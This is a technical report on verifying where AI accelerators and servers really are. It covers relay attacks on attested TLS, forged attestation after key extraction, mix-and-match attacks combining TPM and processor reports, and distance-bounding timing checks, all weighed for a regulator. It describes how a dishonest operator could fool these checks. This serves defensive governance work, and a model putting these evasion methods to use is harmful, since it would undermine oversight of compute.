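Cocos AI published a security advisory in March 2026 and rated the flaw 7.8 out of 10 for severity. Three days later, the flaw entered the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-33697, with a score of 7.5. NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected, on both AMD and Intel processors. MITRE's catalogue entry, *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks* (2026), files the flaw under "Key Exchange without Entity Authentication" and rates the attack as highly complex.

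The consequences for the standard came in July. On 22 July, the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, archived its sample implementation of attestation during the handshake. The IETF draft was withdrawn by its authors the next day. In September, the company Privasys moved its software to attestation after the handshake. These dates come from Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, a working document in which the researchers who found the problem argue for their own remedy. In September, they still considered Contrast and Meta's system vulnerable. They also objected to a successor of the withdrawn draft because its binding value still contained no shared secret.

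Their document lists 14 published advisories and catalogue entries, with the highest scores between 9.0 and 10.0, and they expect 26 more. The 14 concern only three vendors, though, and three of the entries describe the same Cocos AI flaw. The highest score is for a flaw in Contrast's software policies, which failed to detect some substituted programs. One of the two entries at 9.1 is for a version of Cocos AI that accepted reports with an empty binding field. Both are serious programming mistakes, but they could happen wherever the attestation is placed, so they are weak evidence against attesting during the handshake.

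### Binding the report after the handshake

The proposed remedy uses a function that TLS already has, called an exporter. It derives a new number from the secrets of a connection, and both ends can compute this number without revealing their keys. Sardar (2026), in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation and Proposed Solution in Post-handshake Attestation*, describes the procedure as follows:

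1. The client and the server complete an ordinary handshake, with nothing added.
2. The client sends a fresh nonce n through the encrypted connection.
3. Both sides use the exporter and n to compute a value E.
4. The server puts H(public key | E) in the report's free field, where H is a hash function, and the chip signs the report.
5. The server returns the report with its ordinary certificate and signs the exchange with its long-term key.
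6. The client checks the signatures, computes the same hash from its own E and compares.

An attacker with two connections has a different value of E on each, so the report from one fails on the other. The long-term certificate also restores the check on the server's name, whose absence the diversion attacks exploited.

Attestation during the handshake can't reach level 3. The application key depends on every message up to the server's "Finished", including the one that carries the report, so the report would have to contain a value that depends on the report itself. It is less clear whether level 2 would be good enough. Sardar asked the IETF's cryptographers about this in March 2026. By July, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet had concluded in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (2026) that it would not, because the client's handshake key encrypts only one message and exists before the server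 has proved who it is.

Not every attestation during a handshake allows relays. Weinhold and colleagues, Sardar among them, designed theirs to prevent relays by including the shared secret, which the seven failed designs left out. Another proposal, *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026), attests that the server's current value g^y came from inside the protected environment, and needs no changes to applications or TLS software. For a regulator that can accept the extra delay, attestation after the handshake still looks like the better choice. Sardar knew of no attacks on it in April 2026, but his talk summary, *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, describes the formal analysis of this approach as still under way.

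### Whether the hardware was at fault

Van Lare (2026) argues in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the chips did what their makers promised and that the fault lay in how engineers had combined attestation with TLS. This is largely right, since the relays didn't require anyone to forge a signature or extract a chip's attestation key. Van Lare was replying to some headlines that presented the findings as the collapse of confidential computing, the industry's name for work with TEEs.

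Van Lare works for Anjuna, a company that sells an alternative. Its product attests each TEE first, gives a secret only to those that pass, and makes the connection depend on that secret. He writes that this makes it impossible to divert a connection to another location. That seems too strong, because a genuine TEE at site B with the approved software would also pass and receive the secret, unless somebody checked which chip it was.

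The hardware also matters. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues mention a defect that could make some AMD Zen 5 processors return poor random numbers while reporting success. Software that relied on these numbers might create a private key that an attacker could guess, although nobody has shown this happening in attested TLS.

A dishonest operator also has physical access to the machine. If it can read the TEE's memory while a connection is open, it can take the connection's keys along with the server's private key. The exporter value would still match, and the operator could continue the connection from another machine. Channel binding therefore protects a verifier when only the server's private key is stolen, but not when the operator can read everything inside the TEE.

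### A sound connection to a machine somewhere

If the TEE is intact and the exporter value matches, the verifier knows that its connection ends inside the machine whose chip signed the report. But the operator may have moved that machine to site B and left a computer at site A to forward the encrypted messages, as any internet router does. This computer doesn't need to decrypt anything or run a second handshake. Every value matches because the connection ends in the registered chip, which is 300 km from where the verifier believes it to be.

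The machine may also be in the right place but idle. Unregistered accelerators at site B could carry out the training while an approved checking program at site A truthfully reports, over a correctly bound connection, that its own accelerators are idle. Relying on that report also requires binding the accelerators to the processor's TEE, because the connection ends in the TEE and the accelerators are separate chips.

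## Tying processor, accelerator and host to one machine

An AI server usually has one or two processors, several accelerators and a TPM, and each chip signs with its own key. A verifier can therefore receive a set of reports that are all genuine but come from chips in different buildings. Channel binding doesn't prevent this, because it covers only the connection to the processor's TEE.

### An accelerator report from another computer

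In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University announced an attack that exploits this gap. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker with physical access to a server could extract the keys behind Intel's attestations, even though the machine passed Intel's own checks as fully up to date. The equipment cost less than $1,000, and the researchers judged that a hobbyist could carry out the attack.

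Anyone with such a key can sign a report about a protected virtual machine that doesn't exist. The researchers then presented an NVIDIA report from a different computer as if it came from their own. They ran a programming notebook and a front end for a language model without TEE protection, and still passed NVIDIA's attestation.

The attack did not require breaking the GPU, whose report was genuine. The verifier's only evidence that this GPU was attached to this machine was the processor's report, which was forged.

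Extracting keys from processors is an easier way for the operator of sites A and B to cheat than extracting them from GPUs. If each server holds eight accelerators, the 10,000 at site A sit in 1,250 servers. If the processors are registered, the operator would need 1,250 processor keys instead of 10,000 accelerator keys. Without a register, one processor key might be enough. The operator could then report that an approved checking program was running beside every registered accelerator while the accelerators did something else. The verifier could still rely on the identity and firmware reports that the accelerators sign themselves.

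Intel (2025) responded that it still considers physical attacks of this type out of scope. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that no update can repair the processors already in use. They see two defences for now. Users can check that a processor is in a secure place, or accept only listed processors that they know to be in one.

### What the chips have to sign about each other

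Composite attestation combines the evidence from several chips into one verdict. In the weakest form, the verifier sends the same nonce to every chip and checks each signature. This shows that all the reports are fresh, but not that the chips are in the same machine, because an operator can easily pass the nonce to machines in different cities.

Having the GPU also sign a value tied to the processor doesn't help much. Suppose the verifier's nonce is n, the program in the TEE has the public key K, and the GPU receives H(n | K) as its nonce and signs it. A GPU signs any nonce it receives, and neither n nor K is secret, so the operator can compute H(n | K) and submit it to a GPU at site B.

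A better link uses a secret that only the two chips share. The program in the TEE runs a TLS-like key exchange with the GPU, which signs the exchanged values with its attested key. The program can then verify which GPU is at the other end of its encrypted session. It puts a hash of n and that GPU's public key into the processor's report. The processor's signature covers both the program and the hash, and an approved program would include only the key of a GPU with which it had a session.

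This method works only while the processor's key is safe, as TEE.fail demonstrated. It shows that the two chips are communicating, which is slightly weaker than showing that they share a chassis, because an operator willing to accept slow traffic might carry the session over a network.

Engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA have drafted a common format for composite verdicts on Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) includes an optional field for whether all the components are "provably bound to each other", which can be true, false or unknown. The draft doesn't specify how the verifying service should determine the value, so a regulator would have to ask the service what it had checked. The regulator should also read the details below the overall verdict, because the verdict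 in the draft's sample is positive even though the processor's security version is out of date and two Intel security advisories apply to it.

The draft makes two assumptions that suit a customer with secrets to protect better than they suit a regulator. The first is that the hardware stays the same after set-up. The verdict describes only the moment when the service collected the evidence, so it no longer holds if somebody plugs in another GPU. The second is that GPUs don't pass protected data to each other over direct links such as NVIDIA's NVLink. But developers train large models on many GPUs that exchange data constantly, so the machines a regulator cares about most would need a different profile.

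### Data Center Execution Assurance

The processor and GPU can attest to themselves and each other, but not to who has physical access to the server. Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), the design in *Proof of Cloud*, therefore adds a second root of trust. Intel still vouches for the processor, while the cloud provider vouches for the server by certifying its TPM's endorsement key. A verifier who trusts the provider to keep attackers away from its hardware can then check whether a protected virtual machine is running on one of the provider's servers.

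To connect the two, DCEA uses the fact that both record the same start-up. The virtual machine has a virtual TPM, a program on the host computer that imitates the chip. Its registers record the virtual machine's software as it loads. Intel's TDX records the same software in registers inside the processor. They correspond roughly like this:

| What the register records | Virtual TPM registers | Intel TDX register |
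|---|---|---|
| Firmware image of the virtual machine | 0 | MRTD |
| Firmware data and settings | 1 and 7 | RTMR[0] |
| Operating system kernel and start-up parameters | 2 to 5 | RTMR[1] |
| Applications | 8 to 15 | RTMR[2] |

The TPM and the processor group the measurements differently, so their values aren't simply equal. A program inside the TEE may have to go through the TPM's event log and work out what each register should hold. The host can forge the virtual TPM's values but can't alter the processor's, so a careless forgery produces a mismatch. This comparison isn't possible on AMD's current TEE, which measures only the launch and has no registers for what loads afterwards.

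*Proof of Cloud* acknowledges that two servers with the same firmware and software produce the same values, so a match doesn't identify a machine. The identity has to come from the TPM's certificate and the unique hardware number in the processor's report.

#### The mix-and-match attack

DCEA is meant to stop an attack that combines genuine reports from two machines. The attacker starts the protected virtual machine on a server he can open and tamper with, and forwards every TPM request to an honest server in the cloud. The verifier receives a genuine processor report and a genuine TPM report with the cloud provider's certificate, and concludes that the virtual machine is in the cloud. This is Parno's cuckoo attack, except that the verifier can also compare the processor report with the TPM report. That comparison succeeds if the attacker loads the same software on both servers.

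DCEA handles this differently depending on who runs the host. In the managed scenario, the cloud provider runs the host software and the virtual TPM, and the customer gets only a virtual machine. The verifier has to trust the provider to set up its virtual TPMs honestly, because the hardware doesn't enforce it.

In the bare-metal scenario, the customer rents a whole server and installs the host software, which the verifier doesn't trust. The protocol goes like this:

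1. While the server starts, an Intel feature called TXT measures the program that runs virtual machines, the virtual TPM and a small attestation agent. The measurements go into registers 17 and 18 of the physical TPM.
2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those two registers hold approved values. The physical TPM signs a hash of the matching public key.
3. The protected virtual machine gets a report signed with that key. It puts B = H(public key | nonce) into the processor's report.
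4. The verifier recomputes B, compares the registers and checks that the physical TPM's certificate comes from the cloud provider.

If the attacker modifies the virtual TPM, registers 17 and 18 change and the key stops working. The attacker's own key would lack the physical TPM's signature, and a key he swapped in later wouldn't match B. He can't use the approved key on another server because that server's TPM can't unlock it.

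It is less clear what happens if the attacker leaves the key on the honest server and forwards requests to it. The honest server is in the approved state, so its key works. The virtual machine on the attacker's server learns the public key through the host, which the attacker controls, so B could contain the honest server's key. The defence then seems to depend on the approved software on the honest server refusing to sign for a virtual machine on another server. A verifier could avoid relying on that refusal by checking a list of which processor belongs with which TPM.

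#### What the proof assumes

*Proof of Cloud* supports the design with a formal proof. It describes an ideal TEE that can truthfully attest that it is in the cloud, and argues that no outside observer could tell DCEA apart from this ideal TEE, even if an attacker controlled all the host software.

The proof takes several things for granted:

- The makers' keys for the processor and the TPM are sound.
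- Nobody has tampered with the hardware, either in the data centre or before delivery.
- The hardware has no unknown flaws.
- The provider certifies only TPMs in its own buildings, and somebody erases the sensitive keys when a server leaves.

One step also relies on a conjecture from AGATE, the underlying mathematical framework. The assumption about tampering matters most here, because it excludes attacks like TEE.fail. DCEA is meant to show that the processor is in a building where nobody will try to attack it, not to make the processor harder to attack.

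#### What it costs

The researchers ran each operation 500 times to measure the overhead. A report took about 0.3 seconds from a virtual TPM and 0.55 seconds from a physical one. Intel's attestation took about 0.05 seconds on Google's cloud but 1.1 seconds on a local server, probably because the configurations differed. Comparing the registers took another 0.2 seconds.

The estimated total is roughly 0.6 seconds, which fits the managed scenario. Adding up the slower figures gives about 1.85 seconds for a server with a physical TPM, so a verifier could check all 1,250 servers at site A one after another in under 40 minutes. Because the registers describe the start-up, the verifier detects a later change to the host software only when it checks again, but each check is short enough to repeat often.

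Availability is a bigger obstacle than speed. Of the five cloud providers that *Proof of Cloud* compares, only Google fully supported both scenarios on Intel's TDX. Providers also have to issue the TPM certificates. DCEA covers the processor and the host but not the accelerators, so an AI data centre would need composite attestation as well.

### A certificate for each processor

Sakurai argues that the TPM is unnecessary because it is slow and brings weaknesses of its own. In Sakurai's scheme, TEE Anchor, an organisation certifies its own processors, and the verifier compares the permanent identifier in the certificate with the one in the processor's report. The certificate covers the identifier rather than the attestation key because the key changes with every security update, and each change would require a new certificate.

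This helps even if an attacker has stolen a key. The processor maker's certificate ties each key to the identifier of the processor it came from, so a forged report from a machine outside the organisation contains an identifier that the organisation never certified. When the organisation sells or retires a server, it can withdraw its own certificate without waiting for the processor maker.

The comparison added about 5.2 milliseconds to verifying a TDX report and 5.5 to verifying an SGX report, and issuing a certificate took about 6 or 7. This is roughly a hundred times faster than DCEA, but TEE Anchor does not measure the host or cover accelerators. It shows which organisation claims the processor, and the verifier has to infer from this that the processor is somewhere safe.

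### Keys that exist on only one machine

Parts can also be tied together without an operator's certificate. Some processors can derive a key that programs on any other processor can't obtain, and *PRA-TLS* uses this to detect a relay. In Intel's SGX, two protected programs signed by the same developer can derive the same key, but only if they run on the same processor.

One of the two programs is the application that the verifier wants to check. The other assists the attester daemon, a background service that asks the TPM for a report on the host. When the verifier's nonce arrives, the second program encrypts it and passes the result to the first. The first program also encrypts the nonce and compares the two results. If a dishonest application has sent the request to another machine, the results differ and the first program stops.

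The designers checked the protocol with Tamarin, which searches for attacks much as ProVerif does, and found that attacks using replayed, altered or relayed evidence all failed. Setting up a connection took a median of 1,301 milliseconds, compared with 2.758 milliseconds for plain TLS. Creating a new certificate took about 173 milliseconds of that time.

The proof assumes that the host's operating system kernel and the daemon are trustworthy and that only the application may be dishonest. An operator who controls the kernel could let the local program encrypt the nonce as usual and send only the TPM's part of the request to another machine. The TPM report, which is meant to reveal a modified kernel, would then describe the other machine's unmodified kernel. The shared key ties the two protected programs to one processor, but their link to the TPM depends entirely on trusted software.

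Synergía, an earlier system for hospitals, banks and governments that run their own data centres, ties the TPM in directly. Ozga, Faqeh and colleagues (2022), in *SYNERGÍA*, give the TPM a secret that no other TPM has:

1. During start-up, the processor launches a small measured system that contains a protected program, the agent.
2. The agent picks a random number r and adds it to a TPM register, so that the new value is H(old value | r).
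3. The agent stores the expected value on disk, encrypted with a key that only the same program on the same processor can derive.
4. Once the ordinary operating system is running, the agent decrypts the value, asks the TPM for a report and compares.

A TPM elsewhere could reach the right value only if it received the secret r. Malware might steal r during start-up, but the measurements of the start-up software would then be wrong, and the agent checks those too. The agent also compares the TPM's restart count to detect any reboot since r was entered.

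Ozga and colleagues modelled the protocol with and without the random number. Their proof tool found the cuckoo attack when the number was left out, and proved that the agent accepts only the TPM in its own machine when it was included. This result is stronger than the one for *PRA-TLS* because it accounts for malicious software in the operating system and during start-up.

The system's runtime overhead is moderate. A check took 665 milliseconds on average, compared with 2,475 and 5,677 for two existing monitoring systems. Measuring every file raised a server's boot time from 19 to 158 seconds, and the agent added another 8%. The researchers estimated that the system would take about 0.8 seconds to detect that an intruder had switched off the protections.

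Ozga and colleagues note that somebody with physical access to the wiring between the TPM and the processor can make the TPM report measurements of their choice. Synergía therefore first checks that the server is in the right data centre by timing messages to a trusted "beacon" there. Inside the building, it relies on locked cages and access controls. The assumed adversary is a rogue administrator who may control a server's software completely but can't take the server apart.

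### When the data centre belongs to the suspect

How useful these schemes are to a regulator depends on whom it suspects. Under a rule on remote access to AI chips, the suspect may be a customer who rents servers from a cloud company. The bare-metal version of DCEA fits this case well, since the customer controls all the host software but can't open the chassis. *Proof of Cloud* argues that a provider would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain by tampering with its own servers. This is plausible for a large company that sells to banks, but much less so for a developer that wants to hide a training run in its own data centre. A state that owns the data centre may not care about customers at all.

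If the owner is the suspect, each scheme gives it something to exploit:

| Scheme | What the verifier takes on trust from the owner | What a dishonest owner could do |
|---|---|---|
| DCEA | The TPM certificates and the security of the building | Certify a TPM at site B, or extract a processor's key at site A |
| TEE Anchor | The list of processors and their physical security | Certify any processor anywhere, or forge reports with a certified processor's key |
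| PRA-TLS | An unmodified kernel and a TPM that stays in its server | Modify the kernel and send the TPM's requests elsewhere |
| Synergía | The position of the beacon and the locked cages | Move the beacon along with the servers, or tamper with the TPM |

A dishonest owner weakens DCEA and TEE Anchor most, because the protection they add is the owner's signature. In DCEA's managed scenario, the owner runs the virtual TPM and issues the certificate, so it would need no tools to cheat. The TPM's certificate often also names a region and zone, but the provider assigns these labels without measuring the location. Synergía is weakened less, because its link between processor and TPM still works against an owner that cheats only in software. To defeat that link, the owner would have to tamper with individual servers.

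A regulator could keep the mechanisms and replace the owner's signature with another party's. TEE Anchor lets any organisation issue certificates, so an inspectorate could certify the processors it had examined. *Proof of Cloud* suggests that an outside authority could use tamper-evident enclosures and records from intrusion detectors to vouch for servers on private premises. A registry called the Proof of Cloud Alliance already works somewhat like this. Several independent organisations jointly record where each processor is, and adding a machine takes a majority vote. Sakurai considers such procedures expensive, since members may have to witness a machine in person. This objection is fair for a company that trusts its own staff, but for a regulator the expense would provide the independence that an owner's certificate lacks.

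Inspectors could also record which chips share a server. Suppose they record which processor, TPM and eight accelerators are in server 17 at site A. A set of reports combining that processor with an accelerator from server 400 would fail the check, even if every signature was valid. An owner could still extract the processor's key and forge a report that lists the right chips, but it would have to do this for every server it wanted to misrepresent, without leaving traces that inspectors might find on their next visit.

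Even a perfect record of this kind can't show that the owner has moved server 17 to site B, because all its chips would still be together.

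## Timing the reply at close range

If an operator moves server 17 to site B and leaves a computer at site A to forward the challenges, every signature will still be correct. But each challenge and each reply now travels 300 km further. No signal is faster than light, which covers about 300,000 km in a second, so the detour adds at least 2 milliseconds to the round trip. Distance bounding uses such delays to set an upper limit on how far away the responder is.

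### From a delay to a distance

Let T be the round-trip time, d the distance to the prover, p the time the prover takes to work out its reply, and c the speed of light. The challenge and the reply each take at least d/c to arrive, so:

T ≥ 2d/c + p

The verifier can't observe p, but it may know the shortest time t in which any device could work out the reply. Since p is at least t, the inequality still holds with t in its place, and rearranging it gives:

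d ≤ c(T − t)/2

If a reply arrives after 10 microseconds (millionths of a second) and takes at least 4 to compute, the responder is at most 900 m away. A slow responder only looks further away than it is, so a cheat gains nothing by delaying.

Small errors in t cause large errors in the measured distance. Ranganathan, Danev and Capkun point out in *Low-Power Distance Bounding* (2014) that a prover appears about 15 cm closer if it saves 1 nanosecond, a billionth of a second. An error of 1 microsecond changes the measured distance by 150 m, and an error of 1 millisecond changes it by 150 km, half the distance between the two sites.

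In practice a verifier picks a cut-off and rejects later replies. Jangid, Engelmann and Lin (2026), in *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols*, set it at 2D/c + s, where D is the greatest distance they would accept and s is the prover's processing time. The verifier has to choose s generously enough for slow but honest replies. If the genuine device sometimes needs only the shortest time t, an attacker can spend the difference on a relay, and pass from as far away as:

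D + c(s − t)/2

The attacker benefits from variation in the prover's response time, not from slowness itself. If a chip always took exactly half a second, the verifier could subtract half a second from the measured time.

The verifier also has to allow for the fastest equipment an attacker could use. Some early systems sent the challenge by radio and had the prover answer by ultrasound, because sound is about a million times slower than light and much easier to time. An accomplice near the verifier could defeat them by receiving the answer over a radio link and playing it as ultrasound for the last stretch. Hancke and Kuhn (2005), in *An RFID Distance Bounding Protocol*, worried that a dishonest reader could get a contactless card's answer early by speeding up the clock signal it supplies to the card.

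### Exchanging one bit at a time

Ordinary messages are hard to time precisely, because the equipment along the way collects, checks and sometimes resends data before passing it on. In the early 1990s the cryptographers Stefan Brands and David Chaum therefore reduced the timed part to single bits. Their protocol goes like this:

1. The verifier picks n random bits, C1 to Cn, and the prover picks n random bits of its own, R1 to Rn.
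2. The verifier sends C1, the prover immediately answers with R1, and the verifier notes the time. They do the same for the other bits.
3. The prover signs all the bits it has received and sent. The verifier checks the signature against its own record.

A go-between who stands near the verifier has no time to consult a distant prover. He can guess each answer, or he can collect the answers beforehand by sending the prover invented challenges. In the second case, the prover signs the invented challenges, and the signature fails unless they all match the verifier's. Either way, his chance of success is one in two per round, or (1/2)^n over n rounds, which is about one in a million for 20 rounds.

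This version relies on the prover to wait for each challenge. A dishonest prover could send its bits early to appear closer, an attack called distance fraud. Brands and Chaum's second version prevents this. The prover first picks secret bits M1 to Mn and sends a hash of them, so it can't change them later. It then answers each challenge Ci with Ri = Ci ⊕ Mi, where ⊕ gives 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. The prover can't compute this answer before it knows the challenge.

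Hancke and Kuhn wanted a protocol for cheap contactless cards, which are too slow for signatures:

1. The verifier and the card share a secret key K. The verifier sends a nonce.
2. Both run K and the nonce through a hash-like function and get 2n bits, which they split into two rows of n.
3. In each round the verifier sends one random bit. The card answers with the next bit from the first row if the challenge is 0 and from the second row if it is 1, and deletes the bit it didn't use.

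The slow calculation is finished before the timing starts, and looking up a bit takes a few steps of simple circuitry. The protocol also has no signature at the end, but this makes guessing easier. A go-between can question the card in advance with a guessed challenge. Half the time the guess is right and he gets the correct bit. Otherwise the card has deleted the bit he needs, and he has to guess that too. His chance of success is 1/2 + (1/2 × 1/2) = 3/4 per round, or (3/4)^n over n rounds. With 20 rounds he succeeds about once in 315 attempts, and the verifier needs 48 rounds to reduce that to about one in a million.

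| Protocol | Chance of guessing n rounds | Mafia fraud | Distance fraud | Terrorist fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brands and Chaum, first version | (1/2)^n | Stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Brands and Chaum, second version | (1/2)^n | Stopped | Stopped | Not stopped |
| Hancke and Kuhn | (3/4)^n | Stopped | Stopped | Not stopped |

Terrorist fraud works against all three because the prover can give the secret bits for a single run to a helper near the verifier. Later protocols make this harder, but according to Ranganathan and colleagues, every defence assumes that the prover won't also hand over the long-term key.

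A regulator needs to know where those secret bits are stored. If the operator's own software holds them, the operator can send them from site B to site A before the timing starts. The protocols do work against the operator if the bits stay inside a chip that responds only as its maker designed it to, because the operator can then act only as a go-between.

### Parno's objection

TPMs have no circuit for quick one-bit answers, so a verifier would have to time a signature. Parno rejected this in 2008. Identification took the TPMs of the day half a second or more, and the time varied considerably between brands and between attempts on the same chip. Even if it had varied by only 1%, or 5 milliseconds, the verifier's distance limit would have been uncertain by 750 km, since light can travel that far and back in 5 milliseconds.

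### Timing a long run of signatures

One way round this is to time many signatures together. In 2011, Fink, Sherman and colleagues, in *Catching the Cuckoo*, proposed it for public terminals such as voting machines. In their scenario, an attacker puts a fake terminal in front of the user and forwards its challenges to the real one, which is hidden elsewhere. The user has a smart card that holds the real TPM's public key. The card uses the TPM's clock instead of its own:

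1. It asks the TPM for a signed timestamp.
2. It asks for a series of signed reports, each with a new nonce.
3. It asks for a second signed timestamp, checks the signatures and compares the elapsed time with earlier measurements from the untouched machine.

The attacker can't change the signed times, and the relay's delay adds up with every report in the series.

In the tests, a TPM in a Dell desktop computer took about 149 seconds to answer 200 requests, or 0.74 seconds each. This was slow, but the total varied by only about half a millisecond in the largest group of runs. From this and separate timings of smart cards, Fink and colleagues calculated that a relay could add at most 0.82 milliseconds per run without exceeding their 95% limit. To move the data that quickly, the attacker would need a connection of 14.8 gigabits per second. Wireless technology of the time was not that fast, so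 the attacker would have to lay a cable, which somebody might see.

Their calculation covers only the connection's bandwidth, but travel time also limits the attacker. Dividing 0.82 milliseconds among 200 exchanges leaves about 4 microseconds for each, enough for light to reach a machine 600 m away and return. A relay to site B would add 2 milliseconds to each exchange, or 0.4 seconds over all 200.

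The figure of 0.82 milliseconds is too optimistic, however. Fink and colleagues never ran the complete protocol or an actual relay, and they left out the smaller clusters of runs. The TPM's total times fell into clusters about 4 milliseconds apart. The smart cards' total times fell into clusters 0.6 seconds apart, possibly because the researchers tried more than one card. An honest run from a slower cluster would look like an attack, and the researchers acknowledge that false alarms are likely.

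Clusters 0.6 seconds apart could hide a delay of 0.4 seconds, though clusters 4 milliseconds apart wouldn't. A regulator could solve that by using a better device than a smart card. The earlier measurements are a more serious weakness, because an operator who controls the machine's software could slow down the replies while the verifier takes those measurements, then later remove the added delay and use the time for a relay.

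### A trusted device plugged into the server

TEEs allow a different approach, because programmers can choose what a protected program does during the timed phase. Dhar, Puddu and colleagues (2018), in *ProximiTEE*, attach a small trusted device to the server by USB. The fullest account is a doctoral thesis by one of the designers, Puddu (2023), in *Understanding the Capabilities of Privileged Attackers Against Trusted Execution Environments*. It describes the procedure as follows:

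1. The remote verifier, who knows the device's public key, opens an encrypted connection to it.
2. The device requests an ordinary attestation of the protected program on the server and learns the program's public key.
3. The device uses that key to set up an encrypted connection to the program.
4. It sends a random number r through this connection, and the program returns r + 1. The device times the reply and repeats the exchange 50 times.
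5. If enough replies arrive in time, the verifier can communicate with the program through the device.

The attestation signature comes before the timed phase, so it doesn't matter how long signing takes. During the timed phase the program only has to decrypt a number, add one and encrypt the result, which took 6 to 10 microseconds on the test machines and up to 20 under full load. A relay can't produce the answer itself because it doesn't have the connection's key.

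The prototype used a cheap circuit board with a 200 MHz processor. Its designers measured 20 million rounds. Honest replies took 185 microseconds on average, and 95% took between 150 and 200. For the relay, they connected a second computer to the first with a 1 m network cable. They favored the attacker by preparing the answers in advance and halving the measured network delay, as if the attacker's own network hardware were infinitely fast. The relayed replies still took 264 microseconds on average.

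The device accepts the program if at least 15 of the 50 replies arrive within 186 microseconds. By Puddu's calculation, an honest server then fails about twice in 100 million checks, and a relay succeeds with a probability of 3.55 × 10⁻³⁴. That probability is too small to measure in 20 million rounds, so it presumably comes from treating the rounds as independent, which would mean that about one relayed reply in 1,100 met the cut-off. If fast replies come in bursts, a relay has a better chance than calculated, though probably still a small one.

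After the first check, the device repeats the timing check about 83 times a second and closes the connection if two recent replies take 205 microseconds or more. Unplugging the device therefore ends the session. Puddu gives a 0.016% chance of closing a legitimate connection over ten years. But this figure is the square of the chance that a single reply is slow, so it seems to cover only one pair of replies, not ten years. If so, two slow replies in a row would occur about once every 75 seconds, and a permanently installed device would need a more tolerant rule.

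#### Faster networks and stolen keys

Light crosses a 1 m cable in about 3 nanoseconds, so almost all of the relay's extra 80 microseconds came from the computers handling network messages. The designers assume that the attacker has no physical access to the server and can't replace its network hardware, but the operator of site A can replace it. Puddu mentions that InfiniBand, a fast type of data-centre network, has delays as low as 7 microseconds, and concedes that the prototype can't prevent every relay to a neighbouring server over such a network. The USB timings also vary by 10 to 20 microseconds. A device that plugs into the server's internal expansion slots could respond in as little as 1 microsecond and should do better.

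A stolen attestation key defeats this timing check too, because a fake protected program can run on the server itself. The designers propose that the server's owner restart it once from the device, which loads a tiny operating system with no network functions. A protected program then receives a random key from the device and stores it in a form that only the same program on the same processor can read. From then on, that program attests to other protected programs on the processor. An attacker cannot imitate it with a key stolen from another processor.

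This second design requires trustworthy start-up firmware and an honest owner, who presses a button on the device to confirm that the restart is real. An inspector would have to press the button in person and would still have to trust firmware that the operator could have changed.

### When the signature is inside the timed phase

Chakraborty, Hanzlik and Bugiel (2019) tried the opposite arrangement for phones in *simTPM*, which builds a TPM into a SIM card. Because the user can move the card to another phone, the card has to check that the measurements it receives come from the phone it is in. The card sends a nonce to the first code that runs when the phone starts, and that code has to return it signed within a time limit.

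The signature took between 563 and 894 microseconds in 30 measurements, even though the start-up code had the processor to itself, with no operating system to interrupt it, and data passed between the card and the processor in well under a microsecond. With a limit of 721 microseconds, 83% of the honest replies were in time. Chakraborty and colleagues calculated that if 14 good replies out of 30 were enough for the card to accept a phone, an honest phone would fail about three times in a million. That figure is very precise for 30 measurements, because the 83% could easily be off by several percentage points.

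A phone that signs in 563 microseconds leaves an attacker 158 microseconds for the relay, enough time for light to travel almost 24 km and back. Chakraborty and colleagues estimated that a connection of about 6 megabits per second would give an attacker some chance of success, and concluded that attacks on their protocol are feasible.

Their signature was nearly a thousand times faster than the ones Parno had in mind, but the time it took still varied by more than 300 microseconds. It is better to keep signatures out of the timed phase. But a quick reply is useless unless it depends on a secret. Hancke and Kuhn describe a system in which the prover just sends back the verifier's nonce. Anyone close to the verifier could do that, so the reply doesn't show that the real prover is nearby.

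The timed phase therefore needs a secret that a signature links to the right chip. Brands and Chaum make this link after the timed phase by having the prover sign the exchanged bits. ProximiTEE makes it beforehand, because the attestation covers the public key that the device uses to set up the encrypted connection. Hancke and Kuhn need no signature because their card already shares a key with the verifier, but they note that public-key cryptography could set up that key first.

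### An inspector's device at site A

If an inspector carried such a device from server to server at site A, most of the time would go into walking and plugging it in, because setting up a ProximiTEE connection takes less than a second. The main question is what a reply within 186 microseconds proves when the operator may have replaced any of the hardware.

If the verifier assumes that the operator has a perfect network and replies instantly, t is zero and the formula puts the responder at most 28 km away. Site B is 300 km away, so no equipment could get a reply from there in time. This result assumes that the secret stays inside the chip, but it is firmer than the comparison with the 1 m cable because it doesn't depend on what hardware the operator has.

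The device can't rule out that the chip is in another building across the road. A relay over 1 km adds about 7 microseconds, too little to distinguish from the variation in USB timings. To rule out such a relay, chipmakers would have to build something like Hancke and Kuhn's lookup into new chips, which would not help chips already in use. Ranganathan and colleagues list radio prototypes with processing delays between 1 and 100 nanoseconds, so a dishonest prover could shorten its apparent distance by between 15 cm and 15 m.

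Relays inside the hall are a problem only for some purposes. Suppose the inspector plugs the device into server 17 and an accelerator in server 400 answers. The registered accelerator is still at site A, so the result is correct for a regulator who only wants to know where the chips are, but wrong for one who wants to know what server 17 is doing.

None of these experiments involved an accelerator. ProximiTEE was tested on two mini-PCs and a laptop with Intel's older TEE, so its results don't show how regular the timings would be on a busy AI server. The accelerator would also have to take part in the timed exchange, because a reply from the processor's TEE only locates the processor. A program in the TEE could pass the challenge to the GPU through their encrypted session, but this would require a quick GPU operation that uses the session's secret. The verifier would then have to find out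 the fastest the GPU can do this, including when the operator overclocks it.

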